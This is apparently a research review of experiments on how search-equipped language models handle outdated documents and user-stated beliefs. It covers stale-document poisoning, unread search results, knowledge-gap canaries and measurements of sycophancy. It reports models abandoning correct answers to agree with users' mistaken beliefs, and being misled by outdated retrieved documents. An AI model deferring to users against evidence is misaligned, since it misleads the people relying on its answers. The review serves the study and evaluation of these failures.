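*Retrieved but Not Read* reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a lighter OpenAI model, was given the date 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss in March. This record cannot show whether Luna would have answered correctly after reading a current page.

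The researchers tested that step with three open models and about 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026. They asked each model whether a claim naming the old club was accurate. In one condition, the model had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page among ten search results. In another, the researchers put the same page in the prompt. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated claim.

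| Model | No evidence | Search results | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma's errors arose before it read anything. It opened no page in any of its 14 failures and made no errors once it had the text. Supplying the page removed only half of Qwen's errors, so Qwen seems to have had two faults. The transfers happened after Qwen's training data ended, so its low score without evidence does not mean it knew the new clubs. It probably rejected most claims it could not check.

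An assistant can also open the right page but lose the decisive sentence when it extracts text. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) tested this by replaying saved searches up to a point where the extraction step had left out supporting passages. The researchers continued one copy of each run unchanged. In the other, they replaced one extracted passage with a supporting one from the same page. Where the original extract had contained no support, the swap raised the success rate by 16.7 percentage points and reduced later searches by 64%. The query, the page and the number of passages stayed the same, so the choice of passage caused the improvement.

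The model may have understood the right passage even if receiving it does not correct the answer. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built an automatic fact-checker around a small open model and tested it on 293 claims. In one condition, they gave it document collections so small that almost any search would succeed. The model received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settled, and the model had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them.

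In 15 of the 33 cases the model declined to decide. In the other 18 it reached a verdict, and a program that checks verdicts overturned it. For example, one claim stated that Labor Day could not honor workers' contributions. The model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted the claim but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A live assistant may also have software between the model and the user, so an error after retrieval is not always a reading error. (Search still mattered a great deal in this system. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with the full ones, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.)

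### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) ran the reverse experiment. They collected 317 reversals of official guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to defer to federal agencies on unclear laws. For each reversal they stored a question, the current answer, the old answer and a document supporting each answer.

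Stale-document poisoning occurs when a model answers correctly without documents and wrongly after receiving an outdated one. Nobody has to tamper with the document, which was accurate when it appeared. The poisoning rate is

P = (1/|E|) · Σ 1[*aᵢ* ≠ *yᵢ*], summed over the questions *i* in E

Here E is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without documents, and |E| is the number of those questions. For question *i*, *aᵢ* is the model's answer with the outdated document and *yᵢ* is the current answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. E excludes questions that the model already got wrong because the document could not have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

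In the neutral condition, the researchers added one line with the year and the old recommendation, without saying how to use it. On medical questions, 16 of 53 correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B (30%) and 19 of 51 from Qwen2.5 7B (37%) then became wrong. When the researchers told the models to follow the documentation if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Nineteen more answers from each model became wrong, and none of the answers overturned in the neutral condition became correct again.

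The higher rates are partly due to the models following the prompt's instructions. They are still relevant to live assistants, because a developer who tells a model to trust search results over its memory could cause the same errors. Calling the document "most current", without any instruction to follow it, also raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, but made little difference to Llama's.

When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current document instead, no correct medical answer became wrong, and the models gave the current answer to 97–100% of the questions they had not answered correctly before. The researchers conclude that models readily use retrieved evidence but fail to judge which evidence still applies.

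The 97–100% comes from prompts that told the models to follow the document, so it should be compared with the 66% and 75%, not the 30% and 37%. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the 97–100% covers questions that the models had got wrong, while the poisoning rate covers questions that they had got right. A model may be less likely to follow a document when it already has an answer.

Larger models were not reliably safer. When told to follow the document, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 72B lost 85%. An outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. GPT-5.5 lost a smaller share of its correct answers in law (12 of 46) and software (2 of 18), but those samples are small. All these tests used short summaries of a recommendation as documents. Real web pages usually give more clues to their age,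 so these rates may not apply to live search.

### The same document before and after it expires

A current document and an outdated one differ in content as well as age, so comparing them cannot show whether a model takes age into account. Ahmed and colleagues therefore selected 50 reversals for which official sources gave the date when the old guidance stopped applying. They showed each model the old document twice, first with a prompt giving a date on which the guidance was still valid, then with one giving a later date. The document, question, answer options and instructions did not change.

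They measured how often the model chose the old answer while it was valid and subtracted how often it chose that answer after it had expired. A model that always adapts scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
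|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The researchers take this to mean that the larger models can apply a rule about validity but do not infer it from ordinary dates. A simpler explanation is that the dates alone did not give enough information. Many ten-year-old recommendations are still good advice. To reject one, the model needs information that something replaced it, and if that is not in the prompt, it has to come from the model's weights. Once the prompt states the expiry date, the model only has to compare two dates. The smaller models often failed even then, so some models also have trouble with the comparison or with acting on it.

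Most officeholders from August are still in office in December, so in the running example, the date alone does not make an August profile naming Adler suspect. A note that Adler's term ended in September would show that the profile is outdated, but a page written in August cannot contain it. The assistant needs a second source, or a search engine that marks the page as superseded.

Dates have much more influence when a model has two versions of a page to choose between. Oh and colleagues, for example, made models choose the older version by changing only the collection dates. A search engine can also use dates to rank documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking rule that gave equal weight to a document's relevance and its recency, with a small bonus for words indicating that it replaced earlier guidance. When the dates were correct, the rule reduced poisoning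 by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. In law, Qwen2.5 7B's poisoning rate fell only from 64% to 54%. The rule never chose the current document when the dates were wrong.

### Current and outdated passages together

A live search often returns outdated and current pages together. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how an outdated passage affects a model's answers when the current one is also present. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, found sentences whose facts had changed, and used language models to turn them into 96,124 questions. Each question has a current answer and an outdated one, with a supporting passage for both. They tested three models on a sample of 10,000 questions.

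Adding more on-topic passages that did not contain the answer did little harm, but replacing just one of them with the outdated passage did much more. In the table below, the model always received seven passages, including the current one.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
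| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 70.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.9% | 54.3% | 4.6% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. Every search included the current passage, so a retrieval score would count them all as successes. The prompt also included the current date, the date each passage was last changed, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. Finding the right page in an assistant's search results therefore doesn't rule out an outdated source as the cause of the error.

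The order of the passages also affected accuracy. With only the current and the outdated passage in the input, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time when the newer one came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newer passage second, at 70% compared with 42% when it came first. Anyone who supplies a missing passage to test an assistant should try it in more than one position, because the position alone might correct the answer or stop the passage from correcting it.

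Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents out of the search results. At first, their search engine returned an outdated document in its top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Favoring recent documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

The test is a limited guide to current assistants because its models date from 2024 and its outdated passages are earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles. Two versions of an article may differ by a single name, whereas an old news story usually looks quite different from a new one.

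### Earlier wrong answers in the conversation

Even with good evidence, the rest of the conversation can affect the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether models recover from a mistake already in the chat. They used BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have labelled the documents that contain the answers.

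They first asked four open models each question without documents and kept the wrong answers. They then asked again with four levels of evidence:

- no passages
- passages on the topic without the answer
- evidence that did not state the answer
- evidence that did

They tested each level of evidence with four versions of the conversation. One contained no earlier answer. In two others, the assistant had already given the model's own wrong answer, as a guess in one and confidently ("The answer is...") in the other. In the last, the user was certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Within each level of evidence, a model always received the same passages in the same order. The design produced 26,665 test conditions on 709 questions.

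The table shows how the earlier answer changed accuracy, in percentage points, when the passages contained the correct answer.

| Model | Confident assistant | Insisting user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the models almost always dropped their own confident mistake once they had the evidence, but Nemotron did not. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% with no earlier answer to 57.2% after a confident one. The passages were identical and the user had expressed no belief, so neither the search results nor deference to the user can explain the fall. An investigator who asks an assistant to check again in the same chat is also testing the influence of its first answer, which a new chat avoids.

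Pagadala and colleagues point out that the insisting-user condition changes the speaker, the wording and the request at once, so the additional loss of accuracy does not measure how much the models defer to users. They also found that when gpt-oss-120b lost a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. In a smaller experiment with search, they compared the same hedged sentence in the user's turn and in the assistant's. Qwen3.5 repeated the wrong answer 7 points more often when the sentence was in the user's turn, while Nemotron repeated it 7 points less often. Measuring user pressure requires experiments that change only what the user claims to believe.

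The benchmark's questions also differ from "Who heads this government?" because they require combining clues from several documents. The models' earlier answers were mistakes of any kind, not specifically outdated facts.

### Listing a page and delivering its text

Pagadala and colleagues also let two of the models search, and tested three conditions. In the first, they placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, but the model still had to open it. In the second, they put the decisive passages into the model's input at the start. In the third, they supplied unhelpful passages to check whether extra text alone made a difference.

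Placement guaranteed that the page appeared in the results, but the models often did not open it. Nemotron opened a page with decisive evidence in 38–46% of these runs and Qwen3.5 in 36–40%. Delivering the decisive passages had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with delivering unhelpful ones. Better ranking alone would thus have left many errors in place. On another set of questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of documents with the answer that the models found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

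This matters for studies that sort errors by search records alone. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) classified the errors of six models on the same benchmark. They call an error a retrieval gap if the model never found a document sufficient for the answer, and a utilization gap if it found one and still failed. Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of errors for five of the models and 48% for the sixth. But the search tool returned only an extract of each document, so a model could "find" a document without seeing the decisive sentence. In some utilization gaps, therefore, the model may never have opened the page.

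In 19 of 51 runs where Nemotron received the decisive passages, it still kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. When it gave an answer that the scoring program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. If the test had recorded only "not correct", Nemotron would have seemed unable to understand the passages. These experiments used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

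The scoring program can also create an effect that does not exist. Pagadala and colleagues ran a synthetic test on a small model, with and without an earlier wrong answer. They at first counted 154 of 400 answers as correct without the earlier wrong answer and none of 400 with it. All 800 answers were in fact correct. In those marked wrong, the model had added a source marker after the answer, as the prompt requested, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer.

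### Questions whose answers the documents lack

A knowledge-gap canary is a question whose answer the experimenter knows is not in the document store. A system that is supposed to answer only from those documents should decline. If it gives the correct answer anyway, the answer almost certainly came from the model's weights. Ordinary tests cannot show this, because a correct answer from the weights looks the same as one from a document.

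In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded the same collection to three commercial products. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these questions as canaries and asked each one three times, which gave 54 trials per product.

| Product | Canaries answered | Of those, correct |
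|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |

Gemini's 33 correct answers show that it often relied on memory when the documents contained no useful information. Its 20 wrong answers are harder to explain, because it could have remembered something false, made something up or misread a document on the same topic.

Ordinary accuracy rewards answering over declining. Gemini had the highest accuracy across all 1,000 questions, 96.8%, partly because it almost never declined. For this reason, Do Rosario and colleagues also used a score equal to the share of correct answers minus four times the share of wrong ones, counting every answer to a canary as wrong. Canaries aside, a system that is right with probability *p* gains from answering only if *p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8. OpenAI's product had the highest score.

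The comparison between products needs some caution, partly because the three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though they disclose this and released their logs. They found afterwards that only the OpenAI and Gemini systems had instructions to decline when the documents lacked the answer, which makes CustomGPT.ai's low rate more impressive and Gemini's high rate more striking. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differed by one question out of 18, so that difference means little. The canaries were accidental, and the researchers do not make clear whether they searched the other 999 documents for each missing answer.

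These questions have stable answers, so the test measures reliance on memory but not whether the memory is out of date. An investigator could adapt the test by uploading documents about the country that never mention who governs it. If the assistant then answered "Adler", the name would have come from its weights. The method does not work on the open web, where nobody can guarantee that the answer is absent.

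### What outsiders can change

Most of these experiments require control over the model's input. Users of a commercial assistant can't usually remove a search result, correct its date or insert a passage as if the search had found it. They can paste the right article into the chat, but then the evidence comes from the user. Gemini 3 rejected Andrej Karpathy's evidence that the year was 2025 but accepted the same fact from its own search tool. If pasting an article fails to correct an answer, the model may have misread the article or discounted it because it came from the user.

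Uploading documents to a commercial product, as Do Rosario and colleagues did, lets an outsider control what the product can find but not which passages reach the model. The products also differ in how much they report about that step. CustomGPT.ai returned citations with each answer, and Gemini reported whether the search had supplied any text. According to the researchers, OpenAI's public response data had no comparable field, so they could not analyze its failures in the same way.

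Researchers can build their own search tool around a commercial model, but the model may then behave differently. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, GPT-5.6 Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of runs with OpenAI's own search and in 9.9% with the researchers' fixed set of results. The researchers also took the prompts on which Luna had given an outdated answer in live search and repeated them with the fixed results, using seven model configurations. Of these 93 repeats, 12 produced an outdated answer. That was a higher rate than on the other prompts (61 of 1,215), so some prompts are harder than others. But if an outsider rebuilds the search and gets a correct answer, that does not show that the live product's search was at fault, because the rebuilt version may also have changed how the model reads.

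## Experiments that change what the user says they believe

Supplying or removing documents shows how an assistant handles evidence. To test whether it also defers to the user, researchers keep the evidence the same and change only what the user says they believe.

The basic experiment asks one question in three versions. In the running example, these would be "Who heads this government?", the same question followed by "I think it's Adler", and the same question followed by "I think it's Berg". The neutral version gives a baseline. Comparing it with the version that states a wrong belief shows how often a user's mistake changes the answer, and comparing it with the version that states the right belief shows whether a user can also correct the model. The design goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in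 five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, credits Sharma, Tong and colleagues with the first formal definition of sycophancy as confirming a user's mistaken beliefs.

*THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts an answer that agrees with the user as sycophantic only if the model changed it because the user stated a belief. This distinction matters for outdated facts because the user often believes the same old answer that the model would give anyway. If a model answers "Adler" 70 times in 100 to the neutral question, and 75 times in 100 when the user says they believe it is Adler, the user's stated belief accounts for only about five of the 75 answers. An investigator can add a fourth version of the question in which the user says, "I think it's Castel". Castel never held the post, so outdated knowledge cannot explain why a model would answer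 "Castel".

A model can look more knowledgeable than it is when the user states a correct belief. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students asking for help. The accuracy of a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, rose 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell 15 points when the student mentioned a wrong one. The effects were generally much smaller for full-size models.

### Chinese assistants and questions from real searches

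*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes/no questions derived from real Chinese search queries. Each model was tested with reasoning on and off, and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" from its own knowledge, without searching. The table gives the percentages of correct and incorrect answers; the rest were "Uncertain".

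| Model | No belief: correct / incorrect | Wrong belief: correct / incorrect | Right belief: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning off | 53.3 / 20.6 | 51.7 / 26.8 | 57.0 / 21.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 61.3 / 29.3 | 56.1 / 41.4 | 71.0 / 25.7 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning off | 51.5 / 21.0 | 47.4 / 22.1 | 48.1 / 22.6 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning on | 56.7 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 26.9 | 63.9 / 18.5 |
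| Doubao, reasoning off | 44.3 / 12.5 | 42.1 / 21.6 | 52.7 / 15.5 |
| Doubao, reasoning on | 62.8 / 21.1 | 63.0 / 31.1 | 73.1 / 21.8 |

Measuring only accuracy would have missed much of the effect. When users stated a wrong belief, Doubao with reasoning gave as many correct answers as before, but its incorrect answers rose by ten points because it answered "Uncertain" less often.

Liu and colleagues therefore tracked how the answer to each question changed. Reasoning made all three models, Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek, less likely to change a correct answer to "Uncertain", but more likely to change "Uncertain" to the user's error. With reasoning on, Qwen adopted the user's error on 56.1% of the questions it had answered "Uncertain", and Doubao on 39.8%. With reasoning off, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to the user's error and another 18.4% to "Uncertain".

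The right-belief version shows that some of these changes were not deference. Qwen with reasoning answered "Uncertain" 9.5% of the time when the user stated no belief, 2.5% when the user stated a wrong one and 3.4% when the user stated a right one, so stating either kind of belief made it commit to an answer more often. Its answers still depended on what the user believed, as it was incorrect 41.4% of the time after a wrong belief and 25.7% after a right one. DeepSeek without reasoning did almost equally badly whether the user was right or wrong, so most of its changes probably came from the added sentence or from chance.

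With reasoning off, all three models also became more accurate when the user said yes and the true answer was no, which means they moved away from the user's view. They became less accurate when the user said no and the true answer was yes. Stating either belief seems to have made the models more likely to answer "No". This would have looked like sycophancy in an experiment that only tested cases where users wrongly said no.

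### Yielding when certain and when unsure

A model may give in to a user because it was unsure of its answer in the first place. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, present a method called MUSE that measures this uncertainty before the user objects. They ask a multiple-choice question many times and calculate the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of attempts in which the model chose option a, and the sum covers all the options it chose. If a model answers "Berg" 80 times in 100 and "Adler" 20 times, then H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. An even split between the two names gives 1 bit, and 100 identical answers give 0.

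In the second step, the model answers a version with four options. The user then proposes a new option, which is always wrong, and the model must choose between its first answer and the new one. Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", because the model had seemed certain. They treat uncertainty as the cause of switching that becomes more common as entropy rises.

They tested six open models and GPT-5.4 on questions about medicine, economics and business. The table shows how often the models switched.

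| Subject | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H > 0 | Average of seven models, H = 0 | Average of seven models, H > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The contrast was largest for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions. It switched on 7.0% of the questions where it had been certain and 77.2% of the others. Uncertainty made little difference to GPT-5.4 on diagnosis and none to Olmo 3.1 32B on business questions.

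Guo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overestimated sycophancy by ignoring uncertainty. In their own data the overestimate was only 2 to 3 points, measured as the average switching rate across all questions minus the rate at zero entropy. It was small partly because the models were certain about most questions.

Switching at zero entropy is probably not always sycophancy. In the main experiment, the user asked the model to consider an alternative option but did not state a belief. At zero entropy, the models also switched more often when the suggestion was more plausible, and some switched more often when it came from an expert such as the attending physician. The effect of plausibility is easier to explain if the models were treating the suggestion as evidence than if they were only agreeing with the user.

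Zero entropy also shows only that a model's answers are consistent, not that they are correct. A model whose training data ended in August might answer "Adler" 100 times out of 100. If it switches to "Berg" after a user says that Berg has taken over, the method would classify the switch as pure sycophancy, even though the user is right and there is good reason to expect the model's information to be out of date. This did not happen in the experiment because every suggested option was wrong. Guo and colleagues also did not compare their models with versions from before assistant training, so they cannot show that this training caused the switching.

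For a live assistant, it would be better to measure entropy with the search results already in the input. If the assistant reads the article about Berg and answers "Berg" every time, but switches to "Adler" when the user says they prefer him, neither missing evidence nor visible uncertainty explains the change.

### The user as a source and as an audience

Some deference is reasonable, because users are sometimes right. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes separating sycophancy from rational updating as a central difficulty in the field. Bayes' rule shows how rational updating would work in a simple case. Suppose that only Adler and Berg are possible answers, and that users who name one of them are right 80% of the time. A model that is 95% sure of Berg has odds of 19 to 1 in his favor. If a user names Adler, those odds fall by a factor of four to 4.75 to 1, or 83%, so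 the model should still answer "Berg". A model that starts at 60% ends up at 27% and should switch to "Adler". In practice, nobody knows how reliable a particular user is, or exactly how confident the model is.

Shapira and colleagues avoided the need for exact numbers by comparing the user with other sources. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions the models could answer correctly. They then added one sentence supporting a plausible wrong option and attributed it to the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

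The models sometimes followed each of these sources. Credible outside sources changed far more answers than the user did, and the unnamed third party changed fewer than the user. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. These results fit the idea that models treat a user's claim as evidence, even if they give it too much weight.

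A model might still agree with users because they will read its answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and could respond, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief changed about the same number of answers in both conditions.

The models could have ignored the information about who would read the answer. Shapira and colleagues checked this with comprehension questions and a second task, in which the models chose between two options, RELAY and SAFE. RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, while SAFE always earned a fixed number, so in half the versions the better choice depended on the audience. The check was meant to show that the models could use the information when it affected their score.

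#### Shared weights

If deference to users and learning from other sources are the same process, damaging one should also damage the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They estimated how much each weight contributed to 512 sycophantic answers, protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and set 1,000 of the others (about one in ten million) to zero.

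The models then gave in to users less often, including on new questions and with new wording, and did about as well as before on general tasks. They also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, although the researchers had used no such examples to choose the weights. When the researchers repeated the selection with claims from reliable sources instead of users, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples produced 70–85% of the same weights, so the two behaviors share only some of their mechanisms.

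### What is left of the motivated error

A paired belief test cannot show that a model gave a wrong answer to please the user, because a model that misjudges the user's reliability would also change its answer. The audience test makes that motive less likely for factual questions of this kind. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a private grader, it is probably not trying to please the user.

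The word "sycophancy" can obscure this distinction. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word originally implied calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes human agency and motives.

Someone who believes that models seek approval could first reply that training may have taught them to agree. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their views, and that both people and the preference models used in training sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. According to *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of one model update partly to giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model rewarded for agreement could learn to agree automatically and stop adjusting to its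 audience. Approval would still explain how the habit arose.

The audience test may also have been too weak. In both conditions, Shapira and colleagues told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness, so the models had little to gain from pleasing the user even when the user could see the answer. In a stronger test, researchers would tell the model in one condition that the user's rating counts.

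In Shapira and colleagues' own results, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party, which leaves some room for a special effect of the user. But the third party was someone the user had asked or overheard, and a model might reasonably give such secondhand reports less weight. Kim and Khashabi, in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raised it as a follow-up than when the models judged both arguments side by side. This could be deference, but a follow-up also comes last and challenges an answer the model has already given.

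Trying to appear reliable does not always lead an assistant to agree with the user, either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* presents a mathematical model in which bold answers are a sign of knowledge, so an unreliable assistant that wants to appear reliable exaggerates and moves away from what the user expects. Sycophancy can appear once users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, for example if a user who believes that Adler is still in office is more likely to check the answer "Berg" than "Adler".

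Both accounts may be right about different cases. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy. Their outputs were so similar that a text classifier identified the mode only 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the models' internal activations from layer 14 onward. Paired belief tests measure only answers, so they could easily group several mechanisms together.

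### When resisting users also prevents correction

A model that never gives in to users would pass a test in which users state only wrong beliefs. But it would also reject correct information from users who know about recent events, as Gemini 3 did when Andrej Karpathy told it the year. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measured two rates. The first is how often a correct answer becomes wrong when the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" The second is how often a wrong answer becomes correct when the model receives a note with supporting evidence.

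The experiments used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B changed 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3 8B changed 17.1% of its correct answers and corrected 53.7% of its wrong ones.

The researchers then trained the models on pairs of good and bad responses to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this lowered Llama 3.1's rate of giving in by 32.9 percentage points, but also lowered its rate of correcting errors by 53.7 points. But on questions about little-known people and things, the same training lowered its rate of giving in by 41.9 points and raised its rate of correcting errors by 9.6. Training the models to keep correct answers and correct errors at the same time reduced the problem, but each of the four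 models still failed to improve on both measures for at least one dataset.

Much larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to accept a correct suggestion from a credible source.

An instruction in the prompt can have the same drawback. Liu and colleagues told their models not to go along with the user's view unless the facts supported it. When the user was wrong, Doubao without reasoning gave fewer incorrect answers (12.3%, down from 21.6%) but fewer correct ones too (37.8%, down from 42.1%). When the user was right, its correct answers fell from 52.7% to 42.5%. A company that reduced sycophancy this way could make its assistant worse at accepting news from users.

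Ma and colleagues also presented the same evidence as the user's own opinion, by putting "I think" before it. All four models corrected fewer errors, and Qwen3's correction rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. A model that tailors its answers to the user should have corrected more errors, although "I think" may also have made the evidence sound less certain. An investigator who pastes an article into a chat should therefore present it as an article, not as a personal belief.

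### When the belief changes the search

All these experiments fixed what the model could read. In a live assistant, the user's belief can also affect which pages the model finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied this with invented facts, so the models could not rely on memory. Each question had its own collection of 19 to 29 short documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. The model could take up to eight actions to search the collection and open documents.

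One example question was who wrote the invented Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and the correct answer was Dagny Vantiel. In the wrong-belief version, the user said they thought it was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. The table compares the wrong-belief version with the neutral one. The middle columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell and how much less often the model found or opened a document supporting the right answer. The last column shows how often a model that had opened such a document still repeated the user's error.

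| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fall in finding | Fall in opening | Error repeated after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% of 41 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% of 66 runs |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% of 51 runs |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% of 135 runs |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% of 146 runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% of 148 runs |

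Three newer or larger Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

The same mistake by the user therefore caused errors at different stages. GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed to find the correcting documents, but never repeated the user's error after opening one. If an experimenter had simply handed it the right document, it might have seemed immune to the user's belief. Qwen3-Next found the documents but often left them unopened. MiniMax usually opened them and still often repeated the error. (The last column may overstate this, because a wrong answer that merely mentioned the user's candidate also counted.)

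A biased search is not enough to show sycophancy. Luna often repeated the user's candidate in its queries, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words, so the name alone would have brought up documents that supported it. The user had also asked the model to check the name, and searching for it is an obvious way to do that. Xiao and Yu say the effect could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies how models choose evidence to test their own hypotheses, with no user belief involved. When Xiao and Yu asked models to state their own guess before searching, the guess had smaller and less consistent effects than a user's belief did.

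The order of the results also matters. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu gave models the same three results on the first page but swapped the positions of the document supporting the wrong answer and the one supporting the right answer. Putting the wrong one first made nine of ten models detectably more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full without searching, the researchers detected an effect of order in only one. A query that contains the user's mistake could therefore make a wrong answer more likely just by moving a misleading page to the top, even if the correct page is also listed.

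Telling a model to look for opposing evidence helped in some cases. With that instruction, Qwen3-Next opened correcting documents 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points although it opened correcting documents hardly more often, so the instruction must also have changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened correcting documents 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

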